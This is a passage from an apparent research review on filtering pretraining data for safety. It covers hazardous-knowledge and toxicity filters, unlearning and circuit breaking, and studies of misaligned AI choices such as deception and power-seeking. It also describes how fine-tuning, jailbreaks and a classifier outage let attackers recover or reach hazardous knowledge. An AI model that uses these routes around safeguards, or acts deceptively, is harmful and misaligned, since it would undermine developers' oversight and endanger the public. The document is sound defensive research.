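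Rathi and Radford think filtered models refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, which could explain the difference. A document filter leaves scattered medical words in the texts it keeps and removes many ordinary words along with the medical ones, so the line between familiar and unfamiliar is less sharp. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a document filter that removes a lot of good text may make later safety training less precise, and the threshold rule should count that as a harm of over-removal.

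### When the classifier is wrong

Real weapons knowledge is harder to label than medicine, so Rathi and Radford studied what classification errors do. They took their best token classifier, which disagrees with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped some of its decisions at random. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r the share of decisions flipped, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

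For a filter that is 89% accurate, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Additional errors did the most damage to the filter when the error rate was still low.

They address this by lowering the threshold, which trades precision for recall. A filter that removes many more tokens catches nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains. They conclude that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough computation to spare.

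The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments that varied the threshold used the best classifier, not a poor one. Heavier filtering brought the larger models closer to the desired combination of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge, even though it also reduced general knowledge. But a poor classifier would have to remove more good text to reach the same recall. Randomly flipped labels also don't produce the clusters of misses on one topic that a real classifier may produce.

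Token classifiers also have an advantage when good labels are scarce. Rathi and Radford used very small classifiers to label text, then trained larger ones on those labels. At the token level, the larger classifier outperformed the small one, but at the document level it did worse. This could matter to developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger model to do the labelling.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

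Instead of lowering the threshold to avoid misses, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make each miss less harmful. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and delete it after training. It works as follows:

1. If the classifier marks a document as unwanted, the model trains on it, but only the reserved parameters change.
2. If a document is confidently harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off while the model reads it, so the rest learns to manage without them.
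3. If the label is uncertain, the whole model trains as usual.
4. At the end, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Missed documents fall under the third step. But once the reserved parameters have begun to specialize, unlabelled text on the subject also mostly changes those parameters. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring which parameters such text changed most. Deleting the reserved parameters therefore removes much of what the model learned from missed documents.

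They tested the idea on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. With plain filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. When the developers used the new method and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the final model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model.

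Shilov and colleagues then varied both kinds of error together. Unless recall was perfect, their method removed more Spanish than plain filtering did, especially when recall was between 40% and 80%. Plain filtering discarded English stories mislabeled as Spanish, and their method also wasted them, because it used them to train only the parameters it later deleted. Their models were also worse at English than filtered ones over most of the range, although the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

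Two differences may explain why the results were sensitive to missed Spanish, while O'Brien and colleagues found that stricter filtering made little difference. First, almost any Spanish story teaches common words and grammar, so each one the filter misses helps the model learn the language as a whole, whereas a paper on one virus may teach little about another. Second, O'Brien and colleagues compared only filters that were already strict, so their results don't show what would happen if recall fell to 80%.

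A second experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. One filter removed only biology articles, and a broader one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the loss of ability as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

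| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove biology and related subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The broader filter raised the penalty on related subjects from 7% to 67% and barely changed the penalty on biology. General knowledge improved under both filters because other articles replaced the removed ones. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have preferred the broader filter and missed nearly all of the damage it did. The small general losses in the other experiments may likewise hide larger losses in related subjects, although Chen and colleagues tested related science and found no significant drop.

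Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept because their models had at most 254 million parameters and they measured only loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested a related method, which uses separate modules for several subjects, with half of the labels removed. This method also had an advantage over filtering, which treated all unlabelled text as harmless.

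Researchers disagree about how model size affects filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, while Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate classifiers. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If that also holds for hazardous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents will eventually let through enough to teach the model that knowledge, because larger models train on more text.

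Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so those models saw more of the material that the filter missed. Filtering still became more effective relative to no filtering as model size increased, but the larger filtered models also improved at medicine, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. For weapons knowledge, how much the filtered model knows matters more than how far it lags behind an unfiltered one, because an attacker needs a model that knows enough.

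## Filters against toxic and misaligned text

Toxicity was an early target of pretraining filters. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 well-known language models of the time and marks four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM) as filtered for toxic text. Developers rarely explained why they chose a filter or what effect it had, so the team measured this effect.

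The researchers removed documents above a toxicity threshold from two public corpora, C4 (web pages) and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code), and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. Documents were scored by Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that people had marked as profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. The table gives the results for the Pile, relative to a model trained on the full Pile.

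| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Ability to identify toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 99.1% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 97.4% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| List of bad words | 70.7% | −28.0% | −1.6% |

Removing the first 2.6% of the data cut toxic output by 9%. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removed another fifth of the corpus but cut toxic output by only four more percentage points. The word list removed 50% more data than the classifier did at 0.5 and reduced toxic output by about the same amount. At the 0.3 threshold, filtering lowered the toxicity measure by 29% on harmless prompts but by only 12% on toxic prompts.

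Critics of toxicity filters usually point to the last column. Longpre and colleagues trained every model on labelled examples of toxic text before testing how well it identified other examples, so some of the loss from filtering remained after that training. But the loss is small. On one of the four test sets, the heaviest filter lowered the score from 90.7 to 88.4. A developer with no other way to reduce abuse would probably accept that loss.

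Over-removal also hurt performance on subjects unrelated to toxicity. On C4, average question-answering performance fell by 0.7% at a threshold of 0.9 and by 2.7% at 0.3. Longpre and colleagues note that the models had less training data, which may explain some of the drop but not all of it, because removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 instead improved question answering by 1.7% (and increased toxic output by 15.6%). Another reason may be that a strict toxicity filter removes many novels. Books had more profanity and sexual content than the Pile's other sources but also scored well for quality.

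### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any safety training. Li and colleagues asked whether toxic training data would still do harm after a developer had tried to suppress toxic output. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, without removing any of the C4 text. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each level.

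Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, up to 20%. The team then steered the models by finding the direction in their internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way as they generated text. Steering requires no retraining, but a strong push can damage the model's language in general. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's prompts concern minorities and other groups, while RealToxicityPrompts consists of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out abuse. The last column shows the model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

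| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the one trained on 4chan, because strong steering damaged its language more. Comparing them at about the same loss is fairer. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean one on ToxiGen and somewhat less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. At a loss of around 2.85, it was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so the benefit on RealToxicityPrompts is doubtful.

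Few developers rely on steering, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. Li and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model had toxicity scores of 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10% 4chan data scored 27.5 and 13.0. The two models had almost the same loss. Using only 5% 4chan data also helped. With plain training on example answers, adding 4chan data gave an advantage of only about two points on each test.

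The team had first tried out their geometric explanation, that concepts with little data end up tangled with unrelated ones, on a toy model. It had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M)),

or 0.43 in this case. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as the team added examples. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) adds that toxicity is spread across a model's layers. When its researchers tried to unlearn toxicity with a method of the kind used against hazardous knowledge, the results were poor. They also cite evidence that DPO steers around the parts of a model that produce toxic text and leaves them in place.

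Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic training data made models harder to attack. With strong steering, an automated attack got harmful answers from the clean model on 46% of 200 prompts and from the 4chan model on 38.5%, a gap that chance could explain. Without steering, the attack worked on about 80% of prompts for both models.

The effect of low doses of toxic text matters most for setting a filter's threshold. In Li and colleagues' experiments, toxicity after steering was lowest at about 10% 4chan and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Ordinary web text contains far less abuse than that. Longpre and colleagues' strictest definition of toxic, a score above 0.95, covered 2.3% of their version of C4. Filtering such a corpus varies the dose somewhere near the bottom of Li and colleagues' range, where they tested only 0% and 5%. If their result holds there, a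 missed toxic document harms a model deployed without further treatment, but may slightly improve one that gets effective post-training.

### Rewriting and tagging

Developers have alternatives to deleting harmful documents, and Maini and colleagues compared several of them with deletion in models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores for high recall. After pretraining, each model went through safety training and then a round of training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

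| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education based on the same pages | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on harmful text | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that a model which has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the gap is only five points, and another training run might not reproduce it. The filter was also very strict, removing anything with the slightest sign of harm. Maini and colleagues did not test one that removed only the pages scoring 4 or 5, so the result does not show that a moderate filter backfires. Surprisingly, the strict filter did no measurable damage to general performance. The filtered model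 averaged 42.7% on nine general benchmarks, against 42.8% for the model trained on everything.

False alarms were common with some of the classifiers tested. One gave an article about a student's motorized sunglasses a score of 4 for "potential radiation exposure" from the sun. Deleting flagged pages would remove that article from the training data, whereas if the developer rewrites them, the model still trains on the text about the sunglasses, perhaps with an unnecessary warning attached.

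Rewriting has drawbacks. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also replaced toxic training text with cleaner versions, and the resulting models used far fewer toxic words. But their answers to toxic prompts became shorter, and some were empty. Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons all added new material, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from making harmful pages safe and how much from the additional text about good conduct.

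Tagging keeps the original harmful text in the training data. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token at random points in harmful passages, about one for every 20 tokens, and never in safe ones. The model learns to predict the warning wherever text is becoming harmful. When the finished model writes, the software considers several continuations at each step, checks how likely the warning is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. Tags have to be there from the start to work well. When the team introduced them only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, nearly four times as many as when the tags were there from the start.

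Li and colleagues tested two older labelling methods, which attach a toxicity score or a short description to each piece of training text and then ask the model for non-toxic writing. Both roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely lowered it on RealToxicityPrompts, from 31.2 to 28.3 with one method and 30.1 with the other. Such labels also work only if whoever runs the model cooperates, since they can leave out the request for non-toxic writing or the search that uses the warnings.

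O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering, which had protected against biological knowledge, also protects against compliance with harmful requests. They attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered for toxic and harmful text and one unfiltered. One attack retrained the models on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, which the filtered model and its variants resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered ones. Another attack put examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests into the prompt, and the filtered models were substantially less resistant to it on average. Two further attacks mostly failed against both filtered and unfiltered models.

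This fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering works for knowledge but not for dispositions. An attacker has to supply the facts to restore missing knowledge, but a few examples may be enough to show a model what compliance looks like. The models were small, though, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that the finding may not extend to large ones.

### Stories about AI

Tice and colleagues found that filtering out text about misaligned AI can be useful, although the results for toxicity and compliance would suggest otherwise. Their filter for models of 6.9 billion parameters used keywords in two stages, one for general discussion of AI and one for negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

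Other models were trained on data that kept all the text about AI and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well or badly. The team based these documents on 2,671 of the 4,174 test scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
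|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4 | 4 |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |

The filter alone lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first set of scenarios and 18 on the second. Once the data contained documents about well-behaved AIs, the filter lowered them by only 5 and 2 points. Tice and colleagues call filtering and adding the documents together comparable to adding the documents alone. They trained each model only once, so it is unclear whether the remaining difference is real. When they added these documents only at the very end of pretraining, the unfiltered model did slightly better than the filtered one (1% misaligned choices versus 3%).

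High recall therefore matters much less when a developer also adds good examples. Adding a filter that removes nearly all discussion of AI gains a few points at best, and improving a decent filter to an excellent one presumably gains less. However, the content of the good examples seems to matter. Long stories about a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped much less than short documents about specific dangerous decisions.

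The last row of the table is the closest to a direct measurement of the effect of documents that a filter misses. The team added about 7 million documents in which an AI behaves badly, and misaligned choices rose by six points on the scenarios those documents covered but did not rise on the others. The average effect per document is tiny. But the unfiltered model had already been trained on a lot of text about bad AIs, and the first documents to get past a filter may matter more than later ones. Testing this would require training models with, say, half or nine-tenths of the AI text removed.

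The timing of exposure may also matter. Misaligned choices rose to 67% when the bad documents appeared only in midtraining, and to 74% when they made up half of a final billion tokens after midtraining. The rate was only 51% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining and on just as many in midtraining. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. If the pattern is real, bad documents that a filter misses late in training do more harm than those it misses early. A developer might then reasonably filter the midtraining data more strictly, and there is also much less of it to check.

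The filter targeted nearly all discussion of AI, most of which presumably has nothing to do with misalignment, so its precision as a filter for misaligned text was probably low. Removing too much text still did little visible harm. After the same post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests and the unfiltered model averaged 49%. However, none of those tests covered knowledge of AI, which is where the damage would be.

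### What a forced choice can measure

All of these misalignment figures come from questions with two options, so random guessing would score 50%. The unfiltered model's score of 45% is close to that, and it may have failed to tell the options apart rather than had any particular tendency to choose misaligned answers. It also had the strongest tendency of any of the models to choose an option by its position. The team rightly asked each question in both orders, but a model that always picks the first option then scores exactly 50%. Some of the improvement from filtering could therefore come from the model responding more to what the question says.

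Removing text about AI made the model better behaved on the first test but not on the second. In the second, Tice and colleagues gave the models 8,000 personality questions with four options each, such as how to respond to someone who wants to destroy a rival's business. The filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers think it had learned too little about how an AI system would behave, so its answers were closer to chance.

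Neither test lets the model write its own answer, use tools or pursue a plan over many steps. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for more realistic tests. The differences between the models shrank after post-training but did not disappear.

### Whether harmful-looking text is what does the harm

Content filtering assumes that the documents a classifier labels harmful are the ones that make a model behave badly. That assumption is fairly safe for hazardous knowledge but needs testing for harmful dispositions.

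Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested it on emergent misalignment, where narrow bad training makes a model misbehave broadly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of mostly unrelated questions were misaligned. Then they estimated how much each example had contributed, using

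influence of example m = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(m).

φ is a measure of the bad behaviour, and ∇φ measures how it changes with small changes in the model's parameters. ∇ℓ(m) is the corresponding gradient for the model's loss on example m, and H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Giving example m more weight in training shifts the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(m), so the formula estimates how much that shift increases the bad behaviour. Computing H exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so the team used approximations and checked them by removing examples and retraining.

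Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the fifth with the most influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. The team also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and replies. Removing the fifth that it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate.

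In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment at least as much. Apparently some bad advice does much more damage than other bad advice, and developers can't identify it from a label of "bad" alone. The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from one model family were somewhat useful for another, but they worked best on the model that produced them.

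The same experiments suggest that a partial filter may achieve little. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, fewer than 300 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full set did, but training on 1% did not. In that setting, a filter that caught 95% of the bad examples would not have made the model any less misaligned. But the remaining text was all bad advice, whereas in pretraining, harmless text might dilute the examples a filter missed until they had no effect.

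Influence scores can't yet serve as a pretraining filter, because Paulo and colleagues had to train a misaligned model before they could calculate them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the damage beforehand. They assembled more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 training sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asked whether a given training set would make a given failure significantly more common.

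The best language models did badly when the team simply showed them a sample of the data and asked for a forecast. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a measure of how often a case where the failure appears gets a higher probability than a case where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. A more elaborate system scored 0.80. It had a language model investigate the data and rate how strongly they pushed towards each kind of failure, then combined those ratings with how common the failure usually was and how prone the target model already was to it. The most useful signal was the strongest push towards any kind of failure, even if it wasn't the one being forecast. A developer who filters for deception by looking for text about deception could therefore miss data that make a model deceptive by corrupting it more generally.

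The forecasts also helped a classifier find bad rows it had otherwise missed. When the team removed flagged rows from UltraChat, a real set of training conversations, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment. The benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations, which is another reason for caution about results based only on multiple-choice tests.

Recall measured against human or machine labels may therefore be a poor guide to how much harm a disposition filter prevents. Some of the documents the filter misses will have no effect, and some influential ones may not look harmful at all. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the text that looks bad, but it would also remove more good text, a definite loss for an uncertain gain. However, both studies trained finished models on small, concentrated datasets, and neither shows which pretraining documents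 shape a model's disposition.

### An experiment where misses mattered

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Don't Inoculate Everything* for the opposite view, that misses do serious damage and false alarms do almost none. They studied training sets in which nearly every example teaches both something useful and something unwanted, so a filter would have to discard almost all of each set. In one set, the answers use good technical vocabulary but give harmful financial advice.

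With inoculation prompting, the developer can still use such data by adding to every training example an instruction that explicitly asks for the harmful advice. The model then tends to connect the advice with the instruction, which the developer leaves out when people use the model. However, the model sometimes gives the harmful advice without the instruction, which the researchers call leakage, and it may learn less of the good vocabulary.

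Their selective version, which they call stratified inoculation prompting, treats clean examples differently:

1. A classifier or a person picks out a small set of examples that are almost certainly free of the unwanted behaviour, 5% of the total in the main experiments.
2. The developer repeats these until they fill 25% of the training positions, and pairs them with varied ordinary prompts.
3. All other examples keep the instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour.

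Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced leakage substantially and preserved more of the useful behaviour than inoculating everything did.

The researchers then introduced errors. To imitate misses, they replaced some of the clean answers to ordinary prompts with ones that showed the unwanted behaviour, and leakage rose substantially. To imitate false alarms, they put clean answers among the examples that carried the instruction. Leakage barely changed, even when clean answers replaced half of the unwanted ones in that group. A developer using this method should therefore use a strict classifier that treats an example as clean only when there is little doubt.

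The result may not apply to a pretraining filter, because in this method false alarms do little harm and misses do a lot. A wrongly flagged example stays in the training data with a different prompt, so the model can still learn from it, whereas a filter would delete it. A missed example is repeated about five times along with the clean ones, and it teaches the model to misbehave under the prompts meant to teach the opposite. In the main experiments, three-quarters of the training positions contained the unwanted behaviour, while most pretraining text is harmless. Some of the behaviours, such as writing in capital letters or in verse, also have little in common with deception or abuse.

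The result is more relevant to tagging. Maini and colleagues' tags also divide the training data into marked harmful text and unmarked safe text, so a harmful passage that the classifier misses is much like the harmful answers that Dymkiewicz and colleagues hid among the clean examples. A safe passage tagged by mistake is still available to the model. A developer who tags harmful text therefore has good reason to choose a low threshold, even if a developer who deletes it does not. How low to set the threshold is still a guess, since Maini and colleagues varied how densely they placed the tags but not how often the classifier was wrong.

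## Whether a missed document can be corrected later

Once a model has trained on a harmful document, the developer can remove the document only by retraining from scratch. Cheaper remedies change the finished model or put a safeguard around it, and they correct the miss in three senses.

- *Erasure*: the model no longer holds what it learned from the document. Anyone who wants it back has to teach it again.
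- *Suppression*: the model still holds it but does not normally show it.
- *Blocking*: separate software stops the request or the answer, and the model itself stays as it was.

A model fails the test whether the knowledge was erased or only suppressed. One way to tell which happened is to train the model a little further on unrelated text and repeat the test. If the score goes back up, the knowledge was only suppressed.

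### How unlearning and circuit breaking work

Unlearning aims to erase what a model has learned. One of the strongest methods is RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced with the WMDP questions. It changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer.

1. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of other text. Rathi and Radford used medical papers for the first and books from Project Gutenberg for the second.
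2. When the model reads the forget set, training pushes its activations towards a random vector, so that later layers receive noise.
3. When the model reads the retain set, training penalizes any change from the original model's activations.

Put together, training minimizes

‖h(forget text) − u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

where h stands for the new model's activations, h₀ for the original model's, u for the random vector, and α for the weight the developer gives to preserving everything else.

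Circuit breaking also has one goal for each set of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained small add-on matrices at six layers of their 6.9-billion-parameter model to leave the activations unchanged on the retain set. On the forget set, they trained the matrices to turn the activations at right angles to their original direction (h · h₀ = 0), rather than toward a random vector. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of the subject so thoroughly that later layers can't extract anything useful. In a second version, the team also disturbed the activations during training in ways meant to bring the knowledge out, and trained the model to withstand that.

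Neither objective directly targets the parameters that store the knowledge. Both only require the activations to change, and a model can do that by bypassing the knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that describes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as a "wrapper" over abilities that survive underneath.

### What ordinary training brings back

Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. It was slightly better on multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant biology and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden.

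O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology. The circuit-broken models' scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models serve as a control. Training on the same articles didn't help them answer the questions, so the circuit-broken models can't have learned the answers from WikiText and must have retained them all along.

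This result is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes to fix a filter's misses later in an open-weight model. Companies routinely fine-tune such models on their own documents, so a user could undo the safeguard accidentally. An attacker would not need specialist data, which is otherwise probably the most expensive part of an attack.

Rathi and Radford tested unlearning in a different way. They retrained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders. The unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began. The gap between unlearning and filtering also widened as the models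 grew.

The figure of 13 applies only to the strongest kind of token filtering. The ratio was 3 for token filtering that lets the model see medical words without learning to predict them, and 1.5 for document filtering. Most developers who filter for harm remove whole documents, so by this measure they would gain little over unlearning.

That is hard to reconcile with the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, in which the protection from document filtering lasted more than ten times longer than that from post-training methods. The difference may come from what each team measured. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which it might do quickly, but it needs the specific fact to answer a question about a virus. Retraining on medical papers also teaches medicine, so that test can't distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge the model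 learned afresh. The WikiText experiment can, and I would give it more weight if it had covered more than one subject and one size of model.

Circuit breaking has one advantage over filtering, which is that it can stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. Filtered models answered well because the abstract contained the answer, but circuit-broken models still failed. A model with both safeguards also resisted attacks that put worked examples in the prompt better than a model with filtering alone. Circuit breaking is therefore worth adding to a filter, at least while nobody retrains the model. None of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

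All these experiments suppress a whole subject in a model. None tries to remove only what a model learned from a known set of documents that a filter missed. That could be easier, because there is less to suppress. But unlearning and circuit breaking both need a forget set, and a missed document is by definition one that the developer's classifier did not recognize. If the classifier fails to recognize some area of virology, and the developer builds the forget set with the same classifier or the same list of topics, the forget set will probably leave out that area too.

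O'Brien and colleagues also tried to suppress the knowledge by training on false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers in two ways, one with errors only an expert would notice and one with glaring errors, and mixed the results into the midtraining data. The models relearned the subject slightly more slowly under attack, but the team found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models guess the answers.

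### Classifiers around a closed model

A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can leave the knowledge in the model and screen what goes in and out. This is usually done with a classifier that scores the user's request, the model's answer or the model's activations, and stops the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold. A pretraining filter also has a threshold, but the developer can change the classifier's threshold on a model already in use.

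Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company changed its biology classifier after releasing the model. It revised the written rules for what the classifier should stop, adding more detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It then consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The new version stops many fewer harmless biology requests, and the company checked that it still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research content. The company did not have to retrain Fable 5, whereas making the same change to a pretraining filter would have meant repeating the pretraining.

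But Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks found with few resources have defeated even these classifiers. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it, and Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a great deal of traffic had not passed through one.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. A marker for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached any reviewer. Anthropic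 wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. These numbers suggest that few contractors, if any, were seeking a weapon. The backstop was missing for eleven months, so the numbers are not evidence that it worked. The search also relied on another classifier, and nobody can count what that classifier missed. Nor could the search undo the harm of an answer that someone had already read.

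In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, thezvi (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of other such gaps. The commentary also mentions that a few contractors obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview and could talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and thought the risk was low. It estimated the overall biological risk as low but not negligible, which thezvi finds reasonable for now.

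In both incidents, any remaining protection had to come from the model itself. A model without the hazardous knowledge could have revealed little. The value of a low miss rate in a closed model therefore depends on how often the classifiers fail, and the contractor incident gives some reason to think that developers underestimate how often that happens. This kind of failure doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or the classifier's accuracy.

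### Repairing a disposition in post-training

Harmful dispositions look easier to correct, because post-training is meant to change a model's behaviour. Erasure makes less sense here, since a handful of examples can bring bad behaviour back. The important questions are how well the model behaves after safety training and how long the improvement lasts.

Tice and colleagues gave four of their models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including 26,000 about safety. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action in 34% of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs.

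So this post-training did not make up for what pretraining had left out. The 25-point gap measures the benefit of good examples, though, and is little evidence of the harm from missed documents. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs is a better test of that harm. Before post-training, it was the worst of the four on scenarios that matched those documents. Afterwards, it chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, with or without the instruction to be harmless.

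Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the pretraining data contains many examples of it, which is similar to the explanation Li, Chen and colleagues give for toxic text. If so, post-training more than corrected the effect of several million missed documents. But Tice and colleagues also report that adding bad documents in other ways caused an increase in bad behaviour that lasted through post-training, so a developer could not rely on missed documents being the kind that help.

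The post-training was also a poor match for the test, because its safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or abuse, while the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking. The model with good examples got slightly worse during post-training, which the researchers attribute to this mismatch. Safety training aimed at deception might have brought the 34% down much further. But it might only have taught the model to pick the right answer on tests about deception, and a forced choice between two options could not distinguish that from better behaviour.

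### Starting safety training partway through pretraining

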